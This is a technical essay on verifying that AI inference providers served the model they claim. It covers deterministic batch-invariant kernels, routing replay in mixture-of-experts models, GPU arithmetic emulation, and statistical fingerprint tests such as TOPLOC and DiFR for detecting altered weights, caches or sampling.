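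An auditor who allowed every token the same deviation in k would therefore be strict about uncertain tokens and lenient about confident ones. Setting the limit on ε would be fairer. In Yu and colleagues' measurements on a mixture-of-experts model, the spread of ε changed by less than a factor of two while the model's uncertainty, 1 − p, varied by six orders of magnitude.

Yu and colleagues also show that the log needs enough digits. They use k to correct the training, capping large values more tightly as confidence rises. For very confident tokens, the cap became narrower than the rounding of the stored log-probabilities, so the correction was responding to rounding error. Average accuracy fell from 34.78 to 29.02 until they limited how tight the cap could become. An audit likewise can't detect a difference smaller than the last digit in the log. Yu and colleagues also insist on the raw log-probability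 from the moment of sampling, which rules out calculating q afterwards.

### Expert choices

Mixture-of-experts models show larger mismatches because of the router. Suppose the router keeps the two highest-scoring experts for each token, and expert 3 scores highest while experts 5 and 9 are almost tied for second. Rounding can then lead one engine to use experts 3 and 5 and the other to use 3 and 9. The token's hidden state now includes a different expert's output, which changes the inputs to the routers in later layers and can lead them to choose different experts too.

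*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* measured how often this happens. The team generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B and passed them through a training engine. About 10% of the routers' selections differed between the two engines, and 94% of tokens had a different selection in at least one layer. Most of these differences can't have changed the output much, because the estimated KL divergence between the engines was only 1.5 × 10⁻³. The paper computes this estimate by averaging k − 1 − ln k over all tokens, where k is the ratio of the two engines' probabilities for a token. A k of about 1.055 on every token would give the same average. The estimate for Qwen3-8B, a model without experts, was 6.4 × 10⁻⁴.

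When the training engine replays the logged expert choices, which is the paper's remedy, it still computes its own router scores s but uses them only to weight the logged experts. Expert i in the logged set L gets the weight

g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_{j∈L} exp(s_j)

and all other experts get zero. When the server reuses a cached prefix, it doesn't run the router on those tokens again, so the paper stores the expert choices alongside the cached keys and values.

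Replaying the choices halved the KL divergence to 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, close to the level of the model without experts, and made large disagreements about ten times rarer. Zhang and colleagues tried the method on the same model in two training systems, and the mismatch in log-probabilities fell by about 38% in both. The two results may be closer than they look, because the KL estimate grows roughly with the square of a small difference, so halving it corresponds to a fall of about 29% in the typical difference.

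*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report by a team at the online retailer Shopee, describes a larger improvement. In the team's model, which has more than a hundred billion parameters, replay reduced the discrepancy in log-probabilities from the order of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴. The report doesn't define its measure of discrepancy, so these figures can't be compared directly with the others.

Replay can't remove the mismatch entirely, because it fixes only the choice of experts and leaves the rounding in every other operation. Yu and colleagues found that rounding accounts for the many small differences between engines, while disagreement between routers makes the rare large ones much worse. To reduce the small differences, Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, combined replay with higher precision. They ran the same sensitive operations in FP32 in both engines, including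 the router's softmax and the final step that produces the logits. The remaining KL divergence was 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, equivalent to a constant k of about 1.016. Their model uses only one expert per token, so a flip replaces the expert's whole contribution.

An auditor who can run the provider's own serving software would probably do better than these figures suggest, because the two engines in reinforcement learning are different programs. The figures are optimistic in another respect, because the same team keeps the log and does the recomputation and has no reason to falsify anything. Other gaps in the log can matter more than missing router data. *Miles v0.1* warns that replay may have little effect when training and generation run at the same time, because many other factors contribute to the mismatch, and RadixArk left replay off in its demonstration with a 744-billion-parameter model.

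Routing replay takes logged choices as inputs, so an auditor who uses it unchanged trusts part of the log being audited. As with tokens, the auditor can avoid this by computing the router's scores at each layer and checking that the logged experts are at or near the top before using them. A logged expert just below the cutoff is consistent with rounding, but if one ranks far below it, the log is wrong or incomplete.

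### When to store and when to recompute

A provider could avoid most recomputation by storing every hidden state, but the volume would be enormous. For a model with 32 layers, hidden states of length 4,096 and two bytes per number, each token needs

32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes

or about 262 kB. The table compares this with smaller records. A fingerprint is a short summary of a hidden state that an auditor can compare with a recomputed one, and the table assumes that it takes 5 to 20 bytes per token.

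| What the provider stores | Bytes per token | Conversation of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Token ID | 4 | 0.4 MB |
| Fingerprint | 5–20 | 0.5–2 MB |
| Hidden state at one layer | 8,192 | 0.8 GB |
| Hidden states at all 32 layers | 262,144 | 26 GB |

It is better to recompute most hidden states than to store them. A service that handled a billion tokens a day would accumulate 262 terabytes of hidden states daily, compared with 4 gigabytes of token IDs. It would have to store the hidden states for every conversation, whereas an auditor needs to recompute them only for the few conversations that someone disputes or that are selected for a random check.

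Expert choices fall in between. *Miles v0.1* gives about 60 MB for a sequence of 32,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers and eight experts per token, or 1,920 bytes per token. The software uses four bytes for each choice, but one byte is enough for up to 256 experts. Washbourne and colleagues' model picks one of 16 experts, which fits in half a byte, so its 40 layers need at most 20 bytes per token. The time added depends on the software. Recording and replaying the choices lengthened each training step by 32% in one of the systems that Zhang and colleagues tested and by 1.9% in their own, which avoids unnecessary copying between the GPU and the main processor.

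The provider should store whatever the auditor can't derive from the weights and the rest of the log. That covers tokens, random draws, retrieved text, the contents of memory and, for an exact replay, expert choices. The provider should also store any score that led to action against a user. For the suspended account, the hidden state behind the score is also worth keeping, and it takes only 8 kB per request because the probe reads one token at one layer. The auditor can then compare all 4,096 entries with the recomputed ones and detect differences that don't change the score. The provider still needs to keep the weights, because without them nobody can recompute the hidden state to verify the logged copy.

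## Recomputing inference bit for bit

Suppose the provider has kept all 4,096 entries of the hidden state behind the score of 0.902. If honest recomputation always gave the same bits, the auditor could compare the two lists entry by entry, and any difference would mean that something other than rounding had gone wrong. Ordinary servers don't allow this because they change the order of their sums from one run to the next. Engineers can either make a server add in the same order every time, or work out afterwards which order the hardware used and reproduce it.

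### What counts as deterministic

The definition by Qin and colleagues fixes a configuration W and looks only at what a server puts out. At each step the server emits, for some of its requests, a record (ℓ, y), where ℓ is the vector of logits and y the token chosen from it. Let T be everything the server emits during a run, and let view_r(T) be the records that belong to request r, in order. The system is deterministic if, for any two runs T₁ and T₂ under W and any two requests r₁ and r₂ with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state,

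view_r₁(T₁) ≼ view_r₂(T₂) or view_r₂(T₂) ≼ view_r₁(T₁)

The sign ≼ means "is the beginning of", and two logits count as equal only if all their bits match. The definition requires only a shared beginning because one run may have stopped earlier than the other. The records must agree regardless of the server's state when each request arrives, even if one request reaches an idle machine with an empty cache and the other a crowded machine with hours of cached text.

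A server can satisfy the definition without producing correct output, for example by never answering or by returning zero for every logit. An auditor who runs the provider's own software repeats any bug in it, so a perfect match shows only that this software and these weights produce this number. The definition also applies only while W stays the same, so it doesn't guarantee a match with another number format, compiler version or type of GPU.

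Reproducing logits and tokens bit for bit doesn't guarantee that probe scores will match. If the code that computes the score, w·h + b, adds terms in an order that depends on the batch, the score can vary even when the hidden state h doesn't. The provider also has to fix the order of that sum.

### Kernels that always add in the same order

Batch-invariant kernels perform the additions for each token in the same order, regardless of what else is in the batch. Operations that process each entry separately usually need no change. Thinking Machines had to rewrite the three operations that contain sums: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention.

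Normalization divides a hidden state by the root mean square of its entries, which requires a sum of 4,096 squares in a model of the size used here. The usual kernel computes each token's sum on one core, and splits the sum across cores only when a small batch would leave some idle. The batch-invariant kernel always computes each token's sum on one core, even when other cores are idle.

For matrix multiplication, a kernel cuts the output into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a core. A 1,024 by 1,024 output cut into 128 by 128 tiles makes 64 tiles, too few to fill a large GPU. The batch-invariant version uses one tile size and one tensor-core instruction for every batch size, even when this leaves cores idle. The tile size and instruction can still depend on the dimensions of the weights, because those stay the same from request to request.

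Attention needs two changes. The kernel first writes the new keys and values into the cache, so that it always sums over one continuous list instead of handling cached and new tokens separately. It then divides the list into pieces of a fixed size, rather than a fixed number of pieces. With 1,000 earlier tokens and a piece size of 256, it makes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, even though four pieces of 250 would share the work more evenly.

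Recomputing inference bit for bit requires the server's scheduler to split long prompts at points that don't depend on other users' prompts. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a change to SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. Given two prompts of 6,000 tokens, room for 8,192 tokens in each chunk, and an attention piece size of 2,048, the old scheduler filled the chunk with the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. The length of the first prompt therefore determined where the second was cut, which was 144 tokens into its second attention piece. The new scheduler cuts only at multiples of 2,048 and leaves those 144 places empty.

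All this makes inference slower. Thinking Machines generated 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. vLLM, another open-source serving program, took 26 seconds in its normal mode, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode with its two faster attention kernels, and 45% to 55% with a third. LMSYS recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

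Thinking Machines put the loss on matrix multiplication alone at about 20%. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss for the same kernels on one of the multiplications in Llama 3.1 8B. They peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for NVIDIA's standard library, partly because no one had spent much time tuning them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its model, describes two attention kernels for decode that add in the same order. One gives each conversation to a single core, and the other spreads a conversation over several cores when the GPU would otherwise be partly idle. By DeepSeek's own assessment, the remaining overhead for decode is negligible.

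### Where the deterministic modes fail

LMSYS tested SGLang's deterministic mode by running prompts 50 times in different batches and counting the distinct outputs. The normal mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs for one group of prompts, while the deterministic mode always produced one. But two runs can choose the same tokens even when their logits differ in the last digits, and those differences matter when auditing internal values.

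Qin and colleagues compared complete logit vectors bit by bit, in BF16 on one H200 GPU. They tested vLLM and SGLang, each with two attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 (FA3) and a version written in the GPU programming language Triton. They varied the execution in four ways:

- **Batch:** the same prompt alone, and with others in batches of two to eight.
- **Chunk:** the same prompt whole, and in chunks of 64 to 1,024 tokens.
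- **Prefill–decode:** a reply generated token by token, and the same tokens fed back in as part of a prompt.
- **Prefix:** a prompt computed from scratch, and with part of it already in the cache.

The table gives the number of comparisons in which every bit agreed. Vosti is the team's own system.

| Deterministic mode | Model | Batch (of 296) | Chunk (of 90) | Prefill–decode (of 384) | Prefix (of 14) |
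|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FA3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang, FA3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| Vosti | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| vLLM, FA3 | Gemma 3 4B | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, Triton | Gemma 3 4B | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, FA3 | Gemma 3 4B | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
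| SGLang, Triton | Gemma 3 4B | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | Gemma 3 4B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

Three of the four production modes matched everywhere on Llama, but on Gemma all four had mismatches in every category. The modes do help, since vLLM without its batch-invariant mode matched only 53 of the 384 prefill–decode pairs on Llama.

The prefill–decode column matters most for auditing a reply, because the auditor will normally use prefill, which Gond and colleagues estimate is 10 to 100 times more efficient than the server's decode. If an honest provider had run Llama in SGLang's deterministic mode with the Triton kernel, its server would have passed the batch test perfectly, but an auditor with the same GPU and software would have got different logits at 381 of 384 positions. The three matches may be the first tokens after the test's three prompts, which prefill computes in both runs.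 Qin and colleagues trace the mismatches to SGLang's use of different numerical algorithms for prefill and decode.

The auditor could avoid the problem by running the logged tokens through decode one at a time. That is slow, and the batch test doesn't show that it would work, because the test compared only the logits at the end of each prompt. The disputed score of 0.902 is easier to check because it comes from the last token of the prompt, which the provider and the auditor both compute by prefill, so the other three tests apply. If the provider had run Llama in one of the modes that passed those tests, and the auditor had copied its configuration, a result of 0.898 would be hard to attribute to rounding.

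Gemma's mismatches arise partly because some of its layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. FA3 decides whether to apply the window based on a length limit for the whole batch, and this decision also changes how it divides up the sums. As a result, one user's long conversation can change the rounding in another user's short one. In vLLM's Triton kernel, how the prompt is split determines whether the kernel visits blocks of tokens wholly outside the window. Such a block should contribute nothing, but visiting it can reset a running maximum and change later rounding. These effects explain only some of the mismatches.

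The developers hadn't necessarily promised anything better. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation labels the feature a beta and lists the models they have tested, which include Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. They skipped the comparison of decode with prefill for one listed model with windowed attention. An auditor should ask for that test on the provider's exact model, since a statement that the server runs in deterministic mode doesn't show that decode and prefill match on that model.

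### Proving determinism in advance

Tests can cover only some of the ways a server might handle a request. Qin and colleagues built Vosti so they could prove the property for all of them, under stated assumptions. Vosti chooses its kernels once, based on the model and the hardware, and won't run if it has no approved kernel for an operation. It reuses cached text only after comparing the actual tokens, because different texts can share a hash.

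The proof has two layers. In the first, a verification tool called Verus checks the program that schedules requests and manages the cache. It treats each GPU operation as a fixed function without looking at the arithmetic. The central claim concerns the KV cache. Let f_KV(W, h, p) be the keys and values that token p of the text h would get if the model processed the text up to that point from an empty cache. The proof shows that every stored entry for token p always satisfies

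stored entry = f_KV(W, h, p)

with equality in every bit. An empty cache satisfies this trivially. If the claim holds before a step, the new tokens attend to correct entries, so their own keys and values are correct and the claim holds after the step too. The logits then depend only on W and the text so far. The sampler is a fixed function of the logits and its own state, so two requests that start alike stay alike.

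The second layer justifies treating the kernels as fixed functions. It compares a token processed in a large batch with the same token processed alone. For a matrix multiplication, both runs start from zero and process equal inputs in same-sized blocks in the same order, so their running totals match after every block. Attention is harder because a long prefill processes blocks of later tokens that a decode step does not. Vosti's kernel leaves the running result unchanged, bit for bit, when a block contains nothing the current token may attend to, so prefill and decode give the same result.

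The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly, so a defective chip could still break the guarantee. It also assumes that the two layers describe the same data in the same way and that the numbers entering attention are finite, which Vosti doesn't check while running. Verifying the 14,000 lines of engine code took about 65,000 lines of proof, but a computer checks the engine proof in under a minute.

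In tests, Vosti matched in all 5,488 comparisons, 784 for each of seven Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 31 billion parameters. It decoded 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic modes. On a simulated workload of long conversations, it was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and the normal modes of both programs. Prefill, the phase an auditor would use, was slower in Vosti than in vLLM or SGLang. Vosti runs on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, so it can't yet serve the largest models.

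### Generate fast, then check

Gond and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one user needs an exact record. SGLang produced 931 tokens per second when running eleven requests in normal mode. When one of the eleven required determinism, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to about 415 tokens per second.

The LLM-42 system generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and checks them afterwards. Most kernels already perform a token's additions in the same order wherever it sits in the batch, as long as the shape of the input stays the same. To check the new tokens, LLM-42 therefore replays them in windows of a fixed size and fills any empty places with dummy tokens.

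Suppose the last confirmed token is T₀ and the fast kernels have added three candidates after it. LLM-42 checks them by running all four tokens through the model together, which produces the next token after each one. If all three candidates match the check, LLM-42 accepts them and adds the fourth token from the check. If only the first matches, it keeps that one, takes the second from the check, and generates the rest again. In both cases it overwrites the KV cache with the keys and values from the check, because these can differ slightly even when the tokens match.

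Larger windows make LLM-42 regenerate more tokens, because one mismatch discards everything after it. On a stream of chatbot requests, it regenerated 6.8% of tokens with 32-token windows and 46% with 256-token windows. But small windows use the GPU inefficiently, so LLM-42 checks small windows from several requests in one pass.

When one request in eleven needed determinism, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second. When all requests needed it, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the eighth. In the worst of these workloads, it regenerated 11% of the tokens. The current version briefly stops all requests during a check and can't reuse cached text between the turns of a conversation.

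Gond and colleagues don't discuss a complication in auditing such a server. The check confirms tokens, but a probe that reads hidden states during fast generation gets numbers that nobody can reliably reproduce. The provider would have to log scores from the checking pass instead. The auditor should replay the reply in windows of the same shape as that pass used, because LLM-42's prefill may add numbers in a different order.

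Other systems control the shape of the batch from the start. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to fixed shapes and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference on three large models. It works best when many users are active and all need determinism, whereas LLM-42 works best when few users need it. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and layout for runs that have to agree, but lets the text of the other requests change. It doesn't guarantee equal results for different batch sizes, so the log would have to record the size and layout. The auditor could presumably fill the other places in the batch with dummy text, so the provider wouldn't have to disclose what other customers wrote.

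### More than one GPU

When a large model is split across several GPUs, their partial results must also be summed. With three or more partial results, the order of addition can change the rounding and therefore the total, but two give the same total in either order. According to LMSYS, SGLang's deterministic mode worked on one or two GPUs from the start but needed further changes for more. vLLM now adds the partial results in a fixed order, except for some unusual model dimensions that none of its tested models have.

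Even with a fixed order, the auditor can't use a different number of GPUs than the provider, because that changes the partial sums. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* notes that batch-invariant kernels don't solve this problem. Gond and colleagues describe the paper's remedy as kernels that return identical bits however many GPUs share the model. These kernels would help an auditor who can't afford the provider's eight-GPU server, but only if the provider had also used them.

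### Imitating the provider's GPU

Everything described so far requires the auditor to have the same type of GPU as the provider. Badash and colleagues try to remove that requirement with Hawkeye, which reproduces the arithmetic of NVIDIA's tensor cores on an ordinary processor. NVIDIA doesn't fully document this arithmetic, so the team inferred it by running inputs chosen to reveal how the chips add numbers.

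One test shows which numbers the chip adds together first. A tensor core computes each output from 17 terms, a running total and 16 products. The researchers pick a group of terms and make them huge (about a million), with signs that cancel, and make all the others tiny (about a millionth). A tiny number is lost if the chip adds it while a huge one is still in the sum. They then repeat the calculation with the whole group set to zero. If the two results agree, the group cancelled before the chip added any other term to it, so the chip sums that group separately. On the A100's generation, the only group of more than one term to pass was the running total with the first eight products. The test showed that those chips sum the terms in two stages and that Hopper sums them in one.

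Another test measures precision by adding 1, −1 and a small power of two. On the A100's generation, 2⁻²⁴ survived and 2⁻²⁵ disappeared. Using 2⁻²⁵ + 2⁻²⁶ instead, which is closer to 2⁻²⁴ than to zero, also gave zero, so the chip cuts off extra digits rather than rounding to the nearest value. Further tests cover subnormal numbers and the point at which the chip puts an intermediate result back into standard form. Badash and colleagues count 24 binary digits for the A100's generation and 25 for Hopper, while *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) cites studies that found 25 and 26. The counts probably differ because only some include the leading digit, since keeping 2⁻²⁴ next to 1 takes 25 digits.

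The resulting simulator matched the real chips bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 by 16 matrices. The tests covered three generations of NVIDIA hardware (Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper) and 16-bit and 8-bit formats. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) extended the approach in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, building bit-accurate models of four data-center chips, including the newer B200, and checking them on ten million random inputs. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* does the same for three generations of AMD's chips. None of this requires the provider to slow down its server.

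With Hawkeye, the auditor does the extra computation instead. Hawkeye takes 41 to 53 seconds on a laptop-class processor to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. A model with 8 billion weights needs the equivalent of about 480 such multiplications to process 4,096 tokens, which would take roughly five and a half to seven hours, not counting attention. That is tolerable for one suspended account but far too slow for routine checks, although Badash and colleagues expect a GPU version to be faster.

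A more serious gap is that Hawkeye simulates single instructions, while a forward pass chains together an enormous number of them. The software sets the order in which a kernel issues its instructions, and that order can change with the batch. Badash and colleagues write that they only need to know which GPU the provider used, but that is enough only for a single instruction. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reconstructs how a whole kernel chains its matrix instructions together and how it combines partial sums outside the tensor cores, where threads may add their totals in pairs. Batch-invariant kernels would make this easier, because each operation would have one order to reconstruct instead of a different one for every server load. Hawkeye also leaves out attention and sums across GPUs, and its team hasn't yet run a complete model on it. For now, an auditor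 without the provider's type of GPU usually has to settle for an approximate match.

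## Recomputing inference within a tolerance

An auditor whose GPU differs from the provider's should expect a slightly different score even if the provider is honest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) sets up a hypothesis test of whether the difference is larger than an honest provider's machines would produce.

The provider claims to have followed a specification, which fixes the weights, number formats, sampler settings and random seed. Under the null hypothesis, H₀, the claim is true and every discrepancy comes from acceptable numerical noise. Under the alternative, H₁, the provider departed from the specification, whether on purpose or through a bug. The auditor runs the logged tokens through a trusted copy of the model, computes a score S that grows with the discrepancy, and flags the record if

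S > τ

The auditor sets the threshold τ using a calibration set of outputs from trusted machines that follow the specification. If 1% of honest records exceed τ, checking 10,000 honest records will produce about 100 false accusations. A record below τ resembles the honest records in the calibration set, but that doesn't prove it is honest.

Someone has to decide which machines belong in that set. Including several types of GPU protects a larger number of honest providers, but it also raises the threshold, so larger deviations can pass.

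The auditor also needs a reference, because two correct runs can produce different results. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses an idealized full-precision run and measures how far a server's logits are from it. Rounding alone should give these distances a stable distribution, while a substituted model or very coarse number formats should shift it. Karvonen and colleagues instead use a trusted run on ordinary hardware as the reference.

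### Logging the largest activations

A fingerprint should keep the parts of a hidden state that rounding changes least. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest activations, because small ones often come from large numbers that nearly cancel, which magnifies the rounding error.

They compared activations by exponent and mantissa, the two parts of a floating-point number besides its sign. In BF16, for example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2², so its exponent is 2 and its mantissa is 80 (0.625 × 128). The next larger number, 6.53125, has the same exponent and a mantissa of 81. For 2,000 prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, the team compared the hidden states from generation and recomputation at the 2,048th generated token. The exponents agreed for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations but for only 91.5% of all 4,096.

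TOPLOC therefore records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer once every 32 generated tokens. It finds a polynomial that gives the right value at each position and stores the polynomial's 128 coefficients in two bytes each. It uses whole-number arithmetic, so the encoding adds no rounding error. Each record takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token, whereas storing the positions and values directly would take 768 bytes.

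The auditor recomputes the hidden state, finds its 128 largest activations, and evaluates the provider's polynomial at their positions. If the provider didn't record one of those positions, the polynomial returns a meaningless number there, usually with the wrong exponent. In BF16, a record passes if at most 38 exponents differ and, where the exponents agree, the mantissa differences have a mean of at most 10 and a median of at most 8.

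Ong and colleagues tested honest runs on two types of GPU, on one or two GPUs, and with three attention kernels. The largest values across these runs were 28 mismatched exponents, a mean mantissa difference of 6.30 and a median difference of 4. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67 mismatched exponents, and using a different model caused at least 125. The team reports no false alarms or missed changes, but it chose the thresholds after examining many of these results, so the results aren't an independent test of the false-alarm rate.

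Smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and BF16 inference, and they suspect that telling the two apart may require the same device and attention kernel. They didn't test KV cache compression. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails on such minor deviations.

### Comparing random projections

Activation-DiFR, one of the two methods that Karvonen and colleagues propose, summarizes the whole hidden state. It works in four steps:

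1. The provider and the auditor use a shared seed to generate the same matrix P. It has k rows, which are random directions at right angles to one another, and one column for each of the D entries in a hidden state.
2. During generation, the provider multiplies the hidden state h by P and logs the k resulting numbers, f = Ph.
3. The auditor runs the logged tokens through the model, obtains its own hidden state ĥ, and computes f̂ = Pĥ.
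4. The score is the distance between the two fingerprints, d = ‖f − f̂‖.

Take a hidden state with four entries, h = (3, 1, −2, 4), and two directions, (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). The provider logs f = (3, −2). If the auditor gets ĥ = (3.1, 1, −2, 3.9), then f̂ = (3, −1.9) and d = 0.1. The full hidden states are 0.14 apart.

A fingerprint misses only differences perpendicular to all k of its directions, while the disputed probe's score misses any difference perpendicular to w. On average, d² is k/D times the squared distance between the full hidden states. With D = 4,096 and k = 8, d is typically about 1/23 of the full distance, so the auditor can estimate the size of a discrepancy from eight numbers. The method relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which random projections approximately preserve distances, apart from this scaling.

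### Checking the choice of token

Token-DiFR, the other method, needs no fingerprint. It uses the logged tokens, the sampler settings and the seed. Instead of laying probabilities end to end, vLLM and most other modern inference engines sample by adding random noise to the logits and choosing the largest sum:

z_i = ℓ_i + T·g_i

Here ℓ_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and g_i is noise from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution. With this noise, each token wins with exactly the probability that the softmax gives it. The seed fixes all the noise, so the auditor can recompute every z. If t̂ is the token with the largest z in the recomputation and t* is the token in the log, the score is

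δ = z_t̂ − z_t*

The score is zero if the tokens agree. If the sampler's settings exclude t*, δ is infinite, so the method caps the score to keep one token from dominating the average.

Take three candidate tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1, and the noise shown here:

| Token | Logit | Noise | z | δ if this token is in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −0.10 | 1.90 | 0 |
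| B | 1 | 0.88 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| C | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.60 |

The auditor expects A. Rounding could easily explain B, but C would require the difference between two logits to have changed by 1.60. Without the seed, the auditor would know only that C had a probability of 0.09, which is not suspicious.

For this reason, Token-DiFR is harder to fool than a test based on cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p over the logged tokens. In one experiment, a simulated dishonest provider adjusted its settings so that this average matched that of an honest provider. The cross-entropy test then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the deviation.

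Other samplers need different formulas. For an engine that lays probabilities end to end, Karvonen and colleagues treat the random number as slightly uncertain and calculate the probability that it falls in the logged token's interval. They have not tested speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. They expect the log would have to record, for each token, whether the large model accepted it, replaced it, or added it after a fully accepted draft.

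### How many tokens the tests need

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They ran each model in nine configurations, generating up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts. The paper reports about a million tokens per configuration, but the counts in its score tables range from about 380,000 to 810,000.

The reference configuration was vLLM in BF16 on an H200 GPU. Four honest variations used A100 GPUs, split the model across four GPUs, did both, or replaced vLLM with Hugging Face's software. Four faulty configurations used 4-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed. The team averaged the scores over batches of tokens, tuned a classifier on half the data, and tested it on the other half.

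The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. AUC is the probability that a faulty batch scores higher than an honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The strict AUC covers only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches, and is rescaled so that chance is again 0.5.

| Method | Tokens per batch | 4-bit weights: AUC | 4-bit weights: strict AUC | 8-bit cache: AUC | 8-bit cache: strict AUC |
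|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| Token-DiFR | 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| Token-DiFR | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| Token-DiFR | 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| Token-DiFR | 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Activation-DiFR | 2 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.571 |
| Activation-DiFR | 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.700 |
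| Activation-DiFR | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The paper's main figures for detecting 4-bit weights, 300 tokens for Token-DiFR and two for Activation-DiFR, use the ordinary AUC. An auditor who wants few false accusations should plan for somewhat more tokens. Token-DiFR needs more tokens than Activation-DiFR because even a faulty server usually picks the same token as the reference, and each matching token adds zero to the score. With 4-bit weights, the three models matched the reference on 92% to 93% of tokens. Hidden states differ even when the tokens match, so Activation-DiFR gets evidence from every token.

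Activation-DiFR also takes less storage than TOPLOC's fingerprint. The next table gives the smallest record each method needed to detect the 8-bit cache with a strict AUC of at least 0.999. The sizes assume one byte per stored number and fingerprints for only some tokens, so the average can be below one byte per token.

| Model | Provider's GPU | Auditor's GPU | Activation-DiFR, bytes per token | TOPLOC, bytes per token |
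|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | H200 | H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | H200 | H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | A100 | H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, using a different GPU from the provider's made the required record about 26 times larger with Activation-DiFR and 57 times larger with TOPLOC. Even so, 7.25 bytes per token is less than 0.1% of the 8,192 bytes in a complete hidden state of the example model.

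The choice of honest configurations had a similar effect on Token-DiFR. When the auditor matched the provider's hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every fault in all three models. Pooling the honest vLLM configurations made almost no difference for the two smaller models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it made the change in temperature undetectable even in batches of 10,000 tokens. Adding the Hugging Face configuration made the 8-bit cache hard to detect too, although the test still detected 4-bit weights and wrong seeds.

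The Hugging Face configuration had this effect because it matched the reference on only 95% of tokens, while the faulty server with an 8-bit cache matched on 96%. Karvonen and colleagues left the configuration out of their main pool for this model, and they acknowledge that users have to decide which differences to accept. They don't know whether the variation comes from the mixture-of-experts design or from the software. They also suggest a simpler way to calibrate by choosing one reference machine, introducing a small known change such as an 8-bit cache, and tolerating any difference up to that size.

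How the auditor combines the scores also affects which faults are detected. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, picked one of the two most likely tokens at random, regardless of their probabilities. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score missed this bug because the many normal tokens diluted it. A score that counted only the most extreme values detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. An auditor who doesn't know what fault to expect should therefore compute several scores and allow for the extra false alarms.

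### Processing a text and generating it

Suppose a provider logs a Shakespeare sonnet as a model's reply, runs the sonnet through the model, and records the hidden states. An auditor who runs the sonnet through the same weights will get matching fingerprints, even though the model never wrote the sonnet. Fingerprints can establish that some forward pass over the text produces these states, which Karvonen and colleagues call reconstructability, but not that the model's own sampler produced the text, which they call generation authenticity.

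Token-DiFR tests whether the model generated the text by checking each token against the choice that the logits and the seed imply. Most of the sonnet's words would get high scores. The provider should fix the seed before generation starts, because the check depends on the provider being unable to choose it afterward. At temperature 0 the sampler uses no noise, so the auditor can make the same check without a seed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining their two methods when an application needs the highest confidence.

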